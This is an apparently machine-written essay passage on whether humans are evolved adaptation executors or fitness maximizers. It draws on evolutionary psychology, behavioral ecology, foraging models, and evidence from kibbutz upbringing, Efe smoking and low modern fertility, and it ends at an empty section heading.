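# Humans as adaptation executors who still pursue long-range plans

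## Natural selection, adaptations and human plans

Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, describe humans as adaptation executors, meaning organisms that run evolved mechanisms whether or not those mechanisms now help them reproduce. A fitness maximizer, by contrast, would do whatever most helped it pass on its genes in its present circumstances. Humans also train for careers, save for old age and found institutions that they expect to outlive them, and this long-range planning seems at first to fit neither description. The subject also interests writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because humans are the most familiar example of goal-pursuing beings produced by a blind process of selection.

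### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs because organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and random mutations occasionally change what they inherit. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, described the result as a feedback process. Most mutations interfere with reproduction and tend to disappear. A small share improve it, and over generations the organisms that carry them replace the rest of the population. Later improvements build on earlier ones. The process involves no foresight, since each new part spread because of what it did under the conditions of its own time. Useless mutations can also spread by chance, but chance does not produce anything as intricate as an eye.

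In biology, fitness means success in natural selection, not health or strength. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, followed the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, namely the average number of offspring that organisms of that design produce. If a healthy man dies childless in a shipwreck, his death is not evidence about the fitness of his design.

Offspring are only one route by which genes reach the next generation. Brothers, sisters and cousins carry many of the same genes, so a gene can also spread by leading its bearer to help relatives reproduce. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton combined the two routes under the name of inclusive fitness, which is an individual's success in passing on genes, through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives' reproduction. The effects on relatives count at a discount. Hamilton's weights,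 which Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote, are one half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling and an eighth for a cousin. Selection then favors help to a relative when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, *b* the number of extra offspring that the relative gains, and *r* the weight. A woman who forgoes one child and thereby enables her sister to raise three more comes out ahead, since ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1. Biologists credit the three extra children to the helper and leave them out of her sister's inclusive fitness, so that no child counts twice.

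Wild and West say that, as a useful approximation, selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximize inclusive fitness. Something can appear designed for a goal without intending to achieve it. For example, a heart looks designed to keep its owner alive, but it has no thoughts about doing so.

### Adaptations, cues and mismatch

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built because the trait helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not it is useful today. Symons illustrated this with the taste for sugar. Calories were often scarce for human ancestors, and sweet foods tended to contain them, so people who sought out sweet food left more descendants on average. Sweetness is a cue, a perceivable sign that was associated with fitness in the past. Mechanisms for choosing actions have to rely on cues because, as Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explained in *The Past Explains the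 Present*, fitness is a long-run consequence of what an organism does and can't be observed at the moment of choice. A person eating a fig can taste that it is sweet but can't perceive how it will affect their number of grandchildren.

A mismatch occurs when conditions change and a cue, such as sweetness, no longer correlates with fitness. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no food value, and cheap sugar supplies calories to people who already have too many.

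The baseline is the ancestral environment, which Tooby and Cosmides defined as a statistical summary of the recurring conditions that mattered to a particular adaptation, not as a place or period. They weighted each condition by how often it occurred and how much it affected reproduction. The eye therefore has a somewhat different ancestral environment from the capacity for language. Complex mechanisms change slowly, so Tooby and Cosmides gave the last 50,000 human generations a hundred times the weight of the last 500. They allowed for minor exceptions, such as the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk. Mismatch is also partial. Symons counted an environment as novel if even one feature to which a species is adapted lies outside its historical range, but he thought that most of the features that human development depends on, such as gravity and temperature, probably still lie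 within their historical ranges.

### Why a mechanism exists and what a person wants

People eat sweets because they taste good. They also eat them because ancestors who liked foods rich in calories left more descendants. Both explanations are correct, since the first is about what the person wants and the second is about why the mechanism behind that want exists. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished ultimate from proximate causes, which *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, an article on why people do or do not keep up exercise, describes as the "why" and the "how" of behavior. Some biologists would drop the word "ultimate" because they find it too confused, but in *More on how and why* they still want clear distinctions between a trait's cause, function and evolutionary history.

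Explaining how a desire evolved does not reveal a secret motive behind it. A father who gets up at night to comfort a baby wants the baby to be well. The reproductive success of ancestors who cared for their babies explains why he wants this, but reproductive success is not his hidden goal. *Response to Buller*, written by an evolutionary psychologist, quotes the philosopher David Buller's argument that inferring hidden motives from evolutionary considerations misuses Darwinism, and replies that evolutionary psychology's explanations mostly agree with common sense about motives anyway.

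Tooby and Cosmides argued that people slide from "the goal of evolution is fitness" to "the goal of the organism is fitness" because selection is a feedback process, like a mechanism that compares the state of the world with a target and acts to close the gap. Their 1992 chapter describes an imaginary woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who assumes she is a fitness maximizer would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms, if any, produce a liking for salt, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and how available salt was in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

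The same chapter gave the executor idea its usual wording: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The argument is that selection, over many generations, built the mechanisms people inherit, and that these mechanisms and a person's situation together produce behavior. Selection has no further part in the individual decision. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, had earlier compared behavior with digestion. Selection supplied teeth, saliva and an acid-filled stomach, and digestion is what happens when they operate.

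Tooby and Cosmides wrote that some evolved mechanisms probably work by seeking goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but that surely none represents fitness as its goal. They added that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computing system. The idea that humans are adaptation executors does not depend on this stronger claim. Their main opponents were human behavioral ecologists, who predict behavior by asking what would maximize fitness in local conditions.

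The idea reached readers concerned with AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, opened with the sentence from Tooby and Cosmides and explained it using a screwdriver and taste buds. A Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of turning screws was only in the designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer, only a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. The essay does not discuss AI, but the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions, has a wiki entry on the same idea. In that entry, *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor point out that if taste buds tried to maximize fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and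 cheeseburgers distasteful. Other writers later compared natural selection with the training of AI systems.

In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described how the taste bud, an old mechanism, has its effect through a plan. In a rich country, it leads to a desire for chocolate, then a plan to eat more of it, then the eating, and in the end fewer children.

### Long-range plans

A long-range plan consists of a future state that the planner represents, intermediate steps toward it, and present actions that the planner chooses for the sake of those steps. A human body stores fat that may carry it through a later famine, but this is not a plan, because fat cells do not represent the famine. Tooby and Cosmides similarly defined planning as representing past, present and future states of the world, working out the consequences of alternative actions, and matching those consequences against goals. A plan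 is long-range when the future state is years or decades away.

In an invented case, a woman decides at 18 to become a surgeon. Chemistry bores her, but she studies it because medical schools require it. She passes her examinations, trains in hospitals for years and qualifies at 33. She has one child.

Her conduct does not look like fitness maximization. A woman of her energy and ability who aimed to leave as many descendants as possible would be unlikely to devote her most fertile years to examinations and then stop at one child. If her career served her fitness indirectly, through income and standing, one would expect her to use the income to have more children or to help her brothers and sisters have more.

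A 19-year-old who studies chemistry because she wants to be a surgeon does not look like a bundle of reflexes. A tap below the knee makes her leg swing whatever she intends, but any explanation of why she studies has to include her goal, which is still fourteen years away. If the first medical school turned her down, she would apply to a second, and a reflex would not produce that kind of search for another way to the same end.

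Tooby and Cosmides's account allows for someone who plans for years to become a surgeon. They agreed that the capacity to plan is itself an adaptation, and that it let humans live in a wider range of places by improvising new sequences of action. But they denied that planning frees anyone from the past. A planner needs goals and ways to recognize that a goal is near, and on their account both go back to cues that were associated with fitness in ancestral conditions. The surgeon may want other people's respect and the pleasure of mastering something difficult. If respect was associated with fitness among her ancestors, it can motivate her now, even though they had no hospitals. This explanation is plausible, but it does not predict that she would choose surgery over law, or that she would still be pursuing it after ten years.

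### Three claims in the word "executor"

Someone who calls humans adaptation executors may mean that people do not aim at fitness, that their goals come from evolved mechanisms, or both. Sometimes the term also implies that people pursue goals inconsistently, acting on whatever impulse the situation triggers, and that their long-range plans have little effect on what they do.

Tooby and Cosmides argued that people did not evolve to aim at fitness, and that the goals they do have came from evolution. Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that people are inconsistent. Suppose the surgeon has never thought about her genes, and all her goals grew out of evolved desires for respect, skill and her family's company. She still chose a goal at 18 and spent fifteen years acting on it. Consistency depends on whether people's actions over time fit their goals, regardless of where the goals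 came from or whether they serve fitness. Conversely, a man could resolve to have as many descendants as he can and then procrastinate, forget and lose interest.

A person can accept one of the two points that Tooby and Cosmides defended and reject the other. For example, someone could hold that culture supplies most of people's goals and still agree that fitness is not one of them.

A chess program executes instructions at every step while searching many moves ahead for a way to win. The verb "execute" can therefore mislead when it suggests a machine going through fixed motions. Tooby and Cosmides (2005), in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, rejected outright the idea that evolved causes make behavior rigid. They argued that evolved programs respond to information and, in combination, produce very different behavior in different situations.

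The idea that humans are adaptation executors only weakly supports the claim that they are inconsistent. Tooby and Cosmides think the mind contains many specialized mechanisms. If each responds to its own cues, two of them can favor incompatible actions, as when a man who means to lose weight eats cake. But people would be inconsistent in general only if nothing in the mind regularly settled such conflicts in favor of the longer plan, and Tooby and Cosmides did not assume this. In their 1990 paper, they allowed that planning mechanisms may work as a high-level executive, and they proposed that emotions set priorities among competing demands, as when a hungry person meets a predator. The history of selection does not settle how often people follow the longer plan, so researchers have to observe what people do.

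## Whether people execute adaptations or maximize fitness

Evolutionary psychologists and human behavioral ecologists both use natural selection to explain what people do. Evolutionary psychologists look to the conditions in which a person's ancestors lived, whereas behavioral ecologists look to what the person stands to gain or lose now. Several of the main statements on both sides appeared in 1990 in one volume of *Ethology and Sociobiology*.

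### Explaining behavior by past conditions

Tooby and Cosmides argued that present conditions cannot explain why a mechanism exists, because selection has no foresight. If people's behavior suits their present circumstances, this is either a coincidence or the result of an adaptation, which still works only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to it. On this view, a match between behavior and fitness is not an explanation but something to be explained. Tooby and Cosmides compared it to the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which anyone can see on a map but only plate tectonics explains.

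Tooby and Cosmides took their main example from the kibbutzim, the collective settlements of Israel, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from their earliest years. As adults, these children lacked sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explained this by pointing to ancestral hunter-gatherers, among whom children who spent their first years together were usually close relatives. Inbreeding raises the risk of inherited disease, and a mechanism that dampened sexual interest between such children would have prevented a lot of incest. In a kibbutz, the same mechanism leads people to avoid partners who would have been suitable.

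This explanation holds whether the avoidance now raises or lowers fitness. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would instead look for a present advantage, perhaps that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive than someone who has known you since infancy. Tooby and Cosmides complained that a researcher can always find such an advantage by adding further circumstances.

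They did not claim that modern behavior is mostly bad for fitness. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people have on average reproduced very successfully. But better farming and medicine may account for all of that growth, even if many evolved mechanisms no longer help anyone reproduce. Symons gave another reason why counting children reveals little about a particular mechanism. Even if fever is an adaptation for fighting infection, people with high fevers may leave fewer offspring than people who had no fever because they never caught the infection.

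### Predicting behavior from present payoffs

Behavioral ecologists expect organisms to behave in ways that come close to maximizing their fitness in the conditions they face, according to *Human Behavioral Ecology*, a review of the field by Nettle, Gibson and colleagues (2013). A researcher works out what an individual would gain by doing A rather than B, predicts the conditions in which each should be more common, and checks the prediction against what people do. Researchers can rarely measure fitness within a study, so they measure a proxy such as calories, survival or success in finding mates. They expect the method to work in cities as well as among foragers, because selection has given people flexible ways of learning what works in a new place.

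Such a model leaves out how people arrive at their behavior, so using it involves two bets. The phenotypic gambit is the bet that the genetic system does not stop the best strategy from evolving, and the behavioral gambit is the bet that the workings of the brain do not stop individuals from finding it. Suppose a model implies that mothers in some village would raise the most surviving children by spacing births four years apart. A researcher who makes both bets predicts a gap of about four years without knowing whether hormones, feelings or village customs produce it. Smith's *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior* uses "phenotypic gambit" for both bets together and calls it a calculated risk.

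Nettle and colleagues defended the behavioral gambit as a starting point. Researchers must work out what the best behavior would be before they can tell that people fall short of it, and a shortfall then points to something the model left out. They applied the same reasoning to culture. In Fiji, food taboos reduce women's risk of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding. Women learn the taboos from other people, but this does not affect the case that the taboos protect them. Nettle and colleagues granted that the quirks of social learning may explain why useless taboos exist alongside the useful ones. Driscoll (2009), in *On our best behavior*, argued instead that optimality models already face serious problems, that the phenotypic gambit makes those problems worse, and that researchers should give up the gambit in the human case.

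Behavioral ecologists do not usually believe that people want fitness. The zoologist Richard Alexander, in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, wrote that people may seek things several steps removed from reproduction. Someone may want a reputation, which tends to bring power and then wealth, which gives access to what is needed for raising children. The same person may sincerely deny any interest in reproducing. The anthropologist William Irons, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote with approval, similarly wrote that evolution had led people to strive consciously for intermediate goals such as a good diet.

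Both programs can therefore accommodate someone who spends thirty years building a reputation. They differ on whether reputation still leads to reproduction as it once did. Alexander thought that other people made up most of the environment that shaped the human mind, and that this environment has changed less since the Pleistocene than is often assumed. Some evidence supports him. According to Nettle and colleagues, men who succeed by their own culture's standards tend to have more children in many types of society, although the strength of the association varies.

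Alexander also rejected the demand that researchers start with mechanisms. He thought they had to study behavior first, because selection changes a mechanism only through its effects on behavior, and a researcher can't identify a mechanism without some idea of what it is for. Paul Turke, another participant in the 1990 exchange, proposed a compromise in which researchers would discover adaptations by measuring whether behavior is adaptive. Tooby and Cosmides agreed that such studies provide valuable data, but objected that Turke treated the finding that a behavior is adaptive as if it explained the behavior.

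### The prey-choice model

Much of the early work in human behavioral ecology was about food. A hunter in a forest comes across many animals, but while he chases a small one he cannot look for a large one. In *Analyzing Adaptive Strategies*, Winterhalder and Smith (2000) use the prey-choice model of this problem to show how behavioral ecologists construct their models. The goal in the model is to obtain food as efficiently as possible, and the currency is usually calories per hour. The constraints include the hunter's weapons and how common each food is, and the options are the different combinations of foods he could take.

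Suppose that a hunter's present diet brings in *E* calories in *T* hours. These hours include searching and also handling, which means pursuing the food and preparing it. During the same search he comes across another kind of food, which would add *e* calories and take *h* hours to handle. Taking it raises his overall rate of return if

(*E* + *e*) / (*T* + *h*) > *E* / *T*,

which simplifies to

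*e* / *h* > *E* / *T*.

He should take the new food only if its return per hour of handling is higher than the overall rate he gets without it. The table gives made-up figures for a hunter who searches for ten hours.

| Food | Number found | Calories each | Hours of handling each | Calories per hour of handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild pig | 1 | 20,000 | 4 | 5,000 |
| Armadillo | 2 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
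| Small bird | 4 | 300 | ¼ | 1,200 |

If he takes only the pig, he gets 20,000 calories in 14 hours, or about 1,430 an hour. Armadillos yield 3,000 calories per hour of handling, so he should take them too, which raises his overall rate to 26,000 calories in 16 hours, or 1,625 an hour. Birds yield only 1,200 calories per hour of handling, so adding them would lower his overall rate to 1,600.

Whether the hunter should take birds depends on how often he finds pigs, not on how many birds there are. Each bird takes him fifteen minutes and gives him 300 calories, but he could expect to get about 400 in that time by hunting pigs and armadillos instead. If he found only one pig in forty hours of searching, his overall rate from pigs and armadillos would drop to about 850 calories an hour, and he should start taking birds.

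*Foraging Decisions Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers* (Hill, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) reports a test of the model in eastern Paraguay. The northern Ache lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the mid-1970s. By the time of the study, they lived mainly at a mission settlement but still spent about a quarter of their days foraging in the forest. During one four-month period they took 16 kinds of food, and each returned more calories per hour of handling than the Ache's overall rate. If half of the edible foods in the forest met that standard and the Ache chose without regard to it, the chance that all 16 would meet it would be about 1 in 65,000.

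The test is easier to pass than this figure suggests. The overall rate includes search time but the rate for a single food does not, so the foods people take must beat the overall rate on average. The switch from bows to shotguns provided better evidence. Men with bows hunted monkeys and small birds. Shotguns raised the overall rate so much that chasing these animals would have lowered it, and men with shotguns ignored them, as the model predicts. Calories also seem a reasonable stand-in for fitness here, since Hill and colleagues report that men with higher returns had greater reproductive success.

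Other observations fitted the model less well. According to the model, a hunter should take a given food either every time he finds it or never, but the Ache sometimes passed by food that was worth taking. Men averaged 1,339 calories an hour and women 1,221, but women averaged 2,804 on days when the group stayed in one camp, a figure based on only 12 woman-days of work. If men could have gathered as well as these women, they would apparently have doubled their calories by giving up hunting. Hill and colleagues suggested that a calorie of meat may be worth more than a calorie of plant food. This is plausible, but a model becomes harder to refute when researchers can change its currency after seeing the results. Hill and colleagues wanted to allow such changes only when they significantly improve prediction.

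They also acknowledged that the Ache may not have been getting the highest possible return. Foragers who ignore an excellent food have a lower overall return rate, which makes poor foods seem worth taking. Even so, the foraging model did better than the influential rival idea that hunter-gatherers limit what they take because they need little. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985) derived conflicting predictions from the two ideas in *How Much Is Enough?* and found that data from the Ache and other groups generally supported the foraging model.

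Success of this kind does not show that the executor view is wrong. Human ancestors foraged for a very long time, so an evolutionary psychologist would expect people to have mechanisms for doing it efficiently. Shotguns are new, but a hunter who notices how much food different animals provide for the time spent hunting them could adjust to a shotgun without an adaptation for guns. Tooby and Cosmides discussed a related rule, that a forager should leave a patch of food when its yield falls to the average for the area. They pointed out that the rule describes a problem the forager has to solve. It does not specify how the forager estimates the average.

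### The argument that no cue works everywhere

Some behavioral ecologists made bolder claims about the mind. Robin Dunbar attributed the variety of social systems within a species to a single "deep structure rule", such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity." Austin Hughes wrote that people can assess their social environment, determine with reasonable certainty which strategy would maximize their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. Tooby and Cosmides replied that such an all-purpose maximizer is impossible in principle.

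In their argument, decisions have to rely on cues because nobody can observe fitness in advance. A cue is useful only if it predicts a particular outcome, but the same cue can predict opposite outcomes in different environments. Across all possible environments, each cue would occur equally often with every outcome, so it would carry no information. A rule that had to work in all of them could only choose at random, and random choices would not maximize fitness anywhere. They used the kibbutz to illustrate how a cue can predict opposite outcomes in different environments.

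| Childhood | Usual case among ancestors | Possible case in a kibbutz |
|---|---|---|
| Two people grew up together | They are siblings, and avoiding sex prevents inbreeding | They are unrelated, and avoiding sex rules out a suitable partner |
| Two people grew up apart | They are unrelated, and attraction does no genetic harm | They are siblings, and attraction can lead to inbreeding |

The conclusion applies to a mechanism that must work in every possible environment, but an organism needs only one that works in the environments that actually occur. These environments share many regularities, such as causes coming before effects, food relieving hunger and children taking years to grow up. A learner that relied on such regularities could find out which cues go with survival and having children in an unfamiliar place. Tooby and Cosmides themselves said that a procedure can gain information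 if it already reflects some of the causal structure of the environment. Their argument therefore shows that any fitness maximizer must have built-in assumptions, but not how widely those assumptions hold. This matters because Turke had claimed only that conscious planning is general enough to keep modern behavior adaptive, not that it works everywhere.

People on a kibbutz could easily find out who their brothers and sisters were, which would have been a better cue than a shared childhood. A general reasoner trying to avoid inbreeding would have used it. Yet knowing that someone was unrelated did not generally overcome the effect of having grown up with them. This is good evidence that one human mechanism relies on an old cue even when people have better information, but it is not evidence that every possible mechanism would.

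A person can also adopt the explicit aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. Suppose a man reads about natural selection, decides that this is what he wants, and donates sperm at every clinic that will accept him. He can't observe how many great-grandchildren he will have, so he relies on beliefs about cause and effect, as a woman does when she saves for retirement. An evolutionary psychologist could answer that his ability to reason is an adaptation, and that an evolved motive such as pride probably drew him to the project. That may be true, but he would still be aiming to have descendants. His case would show that someone can have fitness as a goal, though it could still be true that people are born without that goal and rarely acquire it.

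Symons used an analogy of Turke's to argue against a general fitness maximizer. A mind whose only rule was to maximize fitness would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win". Such a program would be useless, but a working chess program does have a way to recognize a win, which it combines with the rules of chess and a method for searching through moves. The analogy shows that a goal is not enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out a mind that has the goal along with whatever else it needs.

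### Executing and maximizing as two levels of description

Another reply to the executor view also draws on chess programs. A chess program maximizes its chances of winning by executing instructions, so "maximizing" describes the result and "executing" describes the method. People might likewise maximize their fitness by executing their adaptations, and the contrast between executors and maximizers would then be false.

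Something can execute instructions or adaptations and still be a maximizer, but this does not show that people resemble chess programs in the relevant way. A typical chess program scores the positions that each move could lead to and chooses the move with the best prospects, so an observer can predict its play in a new position by asking what would help it win. If fitness had the same role in people, someone who learned that saccharin has no food value would tend to stop finding it appealing.

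A defender of the reply can say that people maximize *expected* fitness, and that their expectations date from ancestral conditions. Someone who enjoys saccharin is then acting on the outdated expectation that sweet things are nourishing. This account is coherent, but it makes no prediction that differs from the executor view. It can also accommodate any self-defeating act, since some mistaken expectation would always have made the act sensible. To predict anything with it, a researcher first has to discover which cues people respond to, which is what evolutionary psychologists propose to do.

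Behavioral ecologists usually claim that people behave approximately as if they were maximizing fitness in their present conditions, and take no position on what goes on in people's heads. This is more modest than the claim that people calculate fitness, and less empty than the claim about outdated expectations, because observation can show it to be wrong. Alexander had written in an earlier book, which Symons quotes, that culture obviously does not track the interests of the genes precisely, but that historically it has done so "much more closely than we might have imagined."

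### Evidence from novel conditions

The two programs mostly predict the same behavior as long as present conditions resemble past ones. Their predictions differ when a cue no longer has its old consequences. Evolutionary psychologists then expect people to keep following the cue, while a behavioral ecologist who assumes near-optimal behavior expects them to shift toward whatever raises fitness now. The low birth rates of rich countries are the largest case, but some smaller cases are easier to interpret.

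Symons described smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which devastated their health. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to get enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods. Men who smoked had less material wealth than other men, and men with less wealth were less likely to obtain wives. These are only correlations, but it is hard to see what reproductive benefit could outweigh the harm. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that narcotics artificially produce feelings that people once had only while doing something that promoted their fitness. If so, people seek these feelings even when the fitness benefit is missing.

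Nettle and colleagues cite a study of a rural Ethiopian population where the government began to redistribute land that families had previously passed on to their children. Siblings competed with each other for marriage and reproduction only where they inherited land. This seems to favor behavioral ecology, because people had adjusted to a policy that none of their distant ancestors could have encountered. It is also compatible with the executor view, because rivalry over what parents have to give is probably ancient, and people may have been responding to an old cue that happened to remain accurate. The case would count against the executor view only if evolutionary psychologists had named a cue beforehand and people had then ignored it.

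Behavioral ecologists and evolutionary psychologists can both explain away evidence against their views. A behavioral ecologist who finds people acting against their reproductive interests can suppose that some hidden advantage or disadvantage explains the behavior. Symons made this complaint about a study of Tibetan polyandry, the marriage of one woman to several men, which concluded that the practice promoted fitness in certain conditions. He thought the opposite result would hardly have led the researchers to conclude that people lack a disposition to learn adaptively. An evolutionary psychologist can imagine an ancestral environment to suit almost any behavior. Tooby and Cosmides answered that the past is less obscure than critics suppose. Many of its features, such as parasites and the properties of light, still exist, and adaptations are themselves evidence of the conditions that shaped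 them, which leaves less room for invention, though still some.

A fair test would specify the cue in advance and look for a setting in which following it lowers fitness. The kibbutz and Efe cases come fairly close to this, and in both, people followed the cue. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to do whatever maximizes fitness. It is weaker evidence against behavioral ecology as a method, since a model can be a good first approximation for some kinds of decisions but not others. Such models may work well for prey choice because hunters have long practice and find out the same day how well they did.

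### Conditional rules and calibration

The two programs were always closer than their arguments made them seem. Tooby and Cosmides used the cleaner fish to show how one evolved design can have different results in different circumstances. The fish usually begins life female and becomes male when it is the largest in its group. The adaptation is the rule that determines when the fish changes sex, together with the design of the organs involved, rather than either sex itself.

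Behavioral ecologists also look for conditional rules. Winterhalder and Smith describe one of their models, about marriage in societies where a man may have several wives. It assumes that a woman will accept a bachelor who has at least half the resources of a married suitor, and will otherwise become the married man's second wife. An evolutionary psychologist would ask how women judge resources, and a behavioral ecologist would check whether their choices leave them as well off as the model predicts. Smith, himself a behavioral ecologist, saw these questions as parts of one explanation. Inherited information helps build psychological mechanisms, which produce responses to the environment. Those responses affect fitness and so change what later generations inherit.

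Behavioral ecologists have also begun to include mechanisms in their models. Nettle and colleagues give the example of foragers, which tend to avoid risk when the amount of food varies and accept it when the wait for food varies. Simple optimality models do not predict this pattern, but models that include Weber's law do. Under this law, the perceived size of a quantity rises with the logarithm of its actual size, so an extra gram feels like less when the portion is already large. The behavior is close to the best available to a forager with this kind of perception, but this raises the question of why perception evolved to work this way.

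Evolutionary psychologists have also paid more attention to how the same mechanism develops differently in different people. Salmon and Hehman (2026), in *Adaptive calibration in a world of human universals*, argue that all humans share certain mechanisms and that conditions in childhood and later life adjust how these mechanisms work. They cite a study in which mothers invested more in infants with poor reproductive prospects than in their other children when resources were plentiful, but less in those infants when resources were scarce. A behavioral ecologist could make a similar prediction by asking what the mother would gain from each choice.

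Salmon and Hehman still expect mismatches, because the mechanisms adjust to conditions through cues. Someone may now see more highly attractive people in an hour online than an ancestor saw in a lifetime, many of them in edited pictures. If the mind treats these people as local rivals and potential partners, its expectations will be based on a group the person will never meet. Researchers have only begun to test this idea. It illustrates the remaining disagreement, since the ability to adjust to local conditions helps only while the cues that control it are accurate.

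Winterhalder and Smith pointed out that the two explanations cannot both be true of the same behavior. A behavior cannot be both the output of a rule that has stopped working and the best response to present conditions. But each explanation may be true of different behaviors, even in one person. A woman might choose her food about as efficiently as she would by following any model, yet feel no attraction to a man because they shared a nursery.

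## What low birth rates show about human goals

If people who have few children are acting against their reproductive interests, low birth rates are the largest known case of it. Most parents in rich countries could feed and house far more children than they have, and nearly all of those children would survive. Wealth and medicine should have led to very large families if people did whatever most raised their fitness. Instead, families have shrunk, first in rich countries and then almost everywhere.

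### Present birth rates

Demographers usually measure family size by the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the current birth rate for each age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, because parents have slightly more boys than girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. This replacement level is about 2.1 in rich countries and about 2.2 worldwide, because more children die young in poor countries.

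Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, concluded that humanity has probably dropped below replacement fertility for the first time. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a press summary of their paper, they put the world's 2026 rate at no more than 2.19 births per woman, while the United Nations had projected 2.23. Their figure is lower because it includes recent birth counts from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, where births had fallen faster than the United Nations assumed. The difference between the two figures is smaller than the possible error in the statistics, so it is uncertain when fertility fell below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *The Luxury of Children*, gave the year as 2025, while Thompson's interview with him, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*,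 gave it as 2023.

The lowest national rates are less than half the replacement level. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Aris (2026) reported a rate of 0.87 for Singapore in 2025 and about 0.8 for South Korea, even after two years of increases. Thailand's rate in 2025 was also about 0.87, and Colombia's was 1.01. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports that about two-thirds of people live in a country with fewer than two children for every two adults.

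If a fertility rate of 0.8 lasted, each generation would be about 38 percent (0.8 / 2.1) as large as the one before. The table starts with a generation of 1,000 people and assumes constant rates, a replacement level of 2.1 and no migration.

| Total fertility rate | Children's generation | Grandchildren's generation | Great-grandchildren's generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
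| 1.5 | 714 | 510 | 364 |
| 0.8 | 381 | 145 | 55 |

At a rate of 0.8 children per woman, an average gene would have about one-eighteenth as many copies three generations later. South Korea's rate was recently lower, at 0.7, and Works in Progress' *The Economics of the Baby Bust* estimates that each generation there would be about a third as large as the last.

A yearly rate can exaggerate how few children women will have in the end. Suppose every woman in a country has one child at 30, and then all of them decide to wait until 31. For a year nobody gives birth and the rate falls to zero, but each woman still ends up with one child. Demographers therefore also count the children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their fertile years. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound as women have the children they postponed, but not much more unless society changes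 greatly.

People could be maximizing their fitness even when the average birth rate is low. During a famine, for example, a couple might leave the most descendants by having one child and keeping it alive. Testing whether people maximize their fitness requires comparing those who live in the same conditions but have different numbers of children.

### Whether smaller families have more descendants later

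The best adaptive explanation of low fertility is that having fewer children now leaves parents with more descendants later. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise fewer of them than a bird with a smaller brood. Human parents might likewise have more descendants if they have two children with good educations and an inheritance instead of four with neither.

A couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if its children have, on average, twice as many children each. If those two children also keep their families small to pass on the same advantages, the couple falls further behind. To catch up, some later generation has to use its wealth to have more children or to improve its odds of surviving a disaster.

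For *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson used official records to follow, over four generations, the families of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people who had fewer children did better socially and economically, as did the descendants of people of higher social position. The benefit of a small family was greatest when the parents already had a high social position, perhaps because they had more to divide among their children.

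Neither low fertility nor high social position predicted greater reproductive success in later generations, but the number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants they had in the long run. Only half of the adaptive explanation held up. Small families did produce better-placed children, but those children did not have enough children of their own to make up for the smaller family size.

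Other populations show the same pattern. Lawson and Chen (2025), in *When parental care hurts*, reviewed research on several high-income populations and reported that people who have more children consistently have more long-term descendants. Growing up with fewer siblings tends to improve health and social standing, but these benefits have little influence on how many children someone has. Some mathematical models describe conditions under which low fertility would lead to more descendants in the long run, but Lawson and Chen argued that the evidence sharply contradicts them. They concluded that low fertility and the intensive parenting that accompanies it are maladaptive for parents. David Lawson worked on both the Swedish study and the review, so the two are not fully independent.

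The Swedish evidence has some limits. Family size was not randomly assigned, and people from small families may have learned to prefer them, in which case their low fertility could hide some benefit of their wealth. Four generations may also be too few if family wealth matters mainly in rare catastrophes. Sweden was at peace for the whole period, and its welfare state protected people with poor parents from the worst consequences of poverty. A defender of the adaptive explanation can appeal to some future disaster, but would have to explain why the benefit would outweigh a loss that begins with the first generation.

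Helping relatives cannot be the general explanation for low birth rates either. Under Hamilton's rule, someone who forgoes two children would have to enable a sibling to raise more than four extra ones. This may happen in a few families, but it cannot be common in a country where siblings are also having one child or none.

### Investment in children

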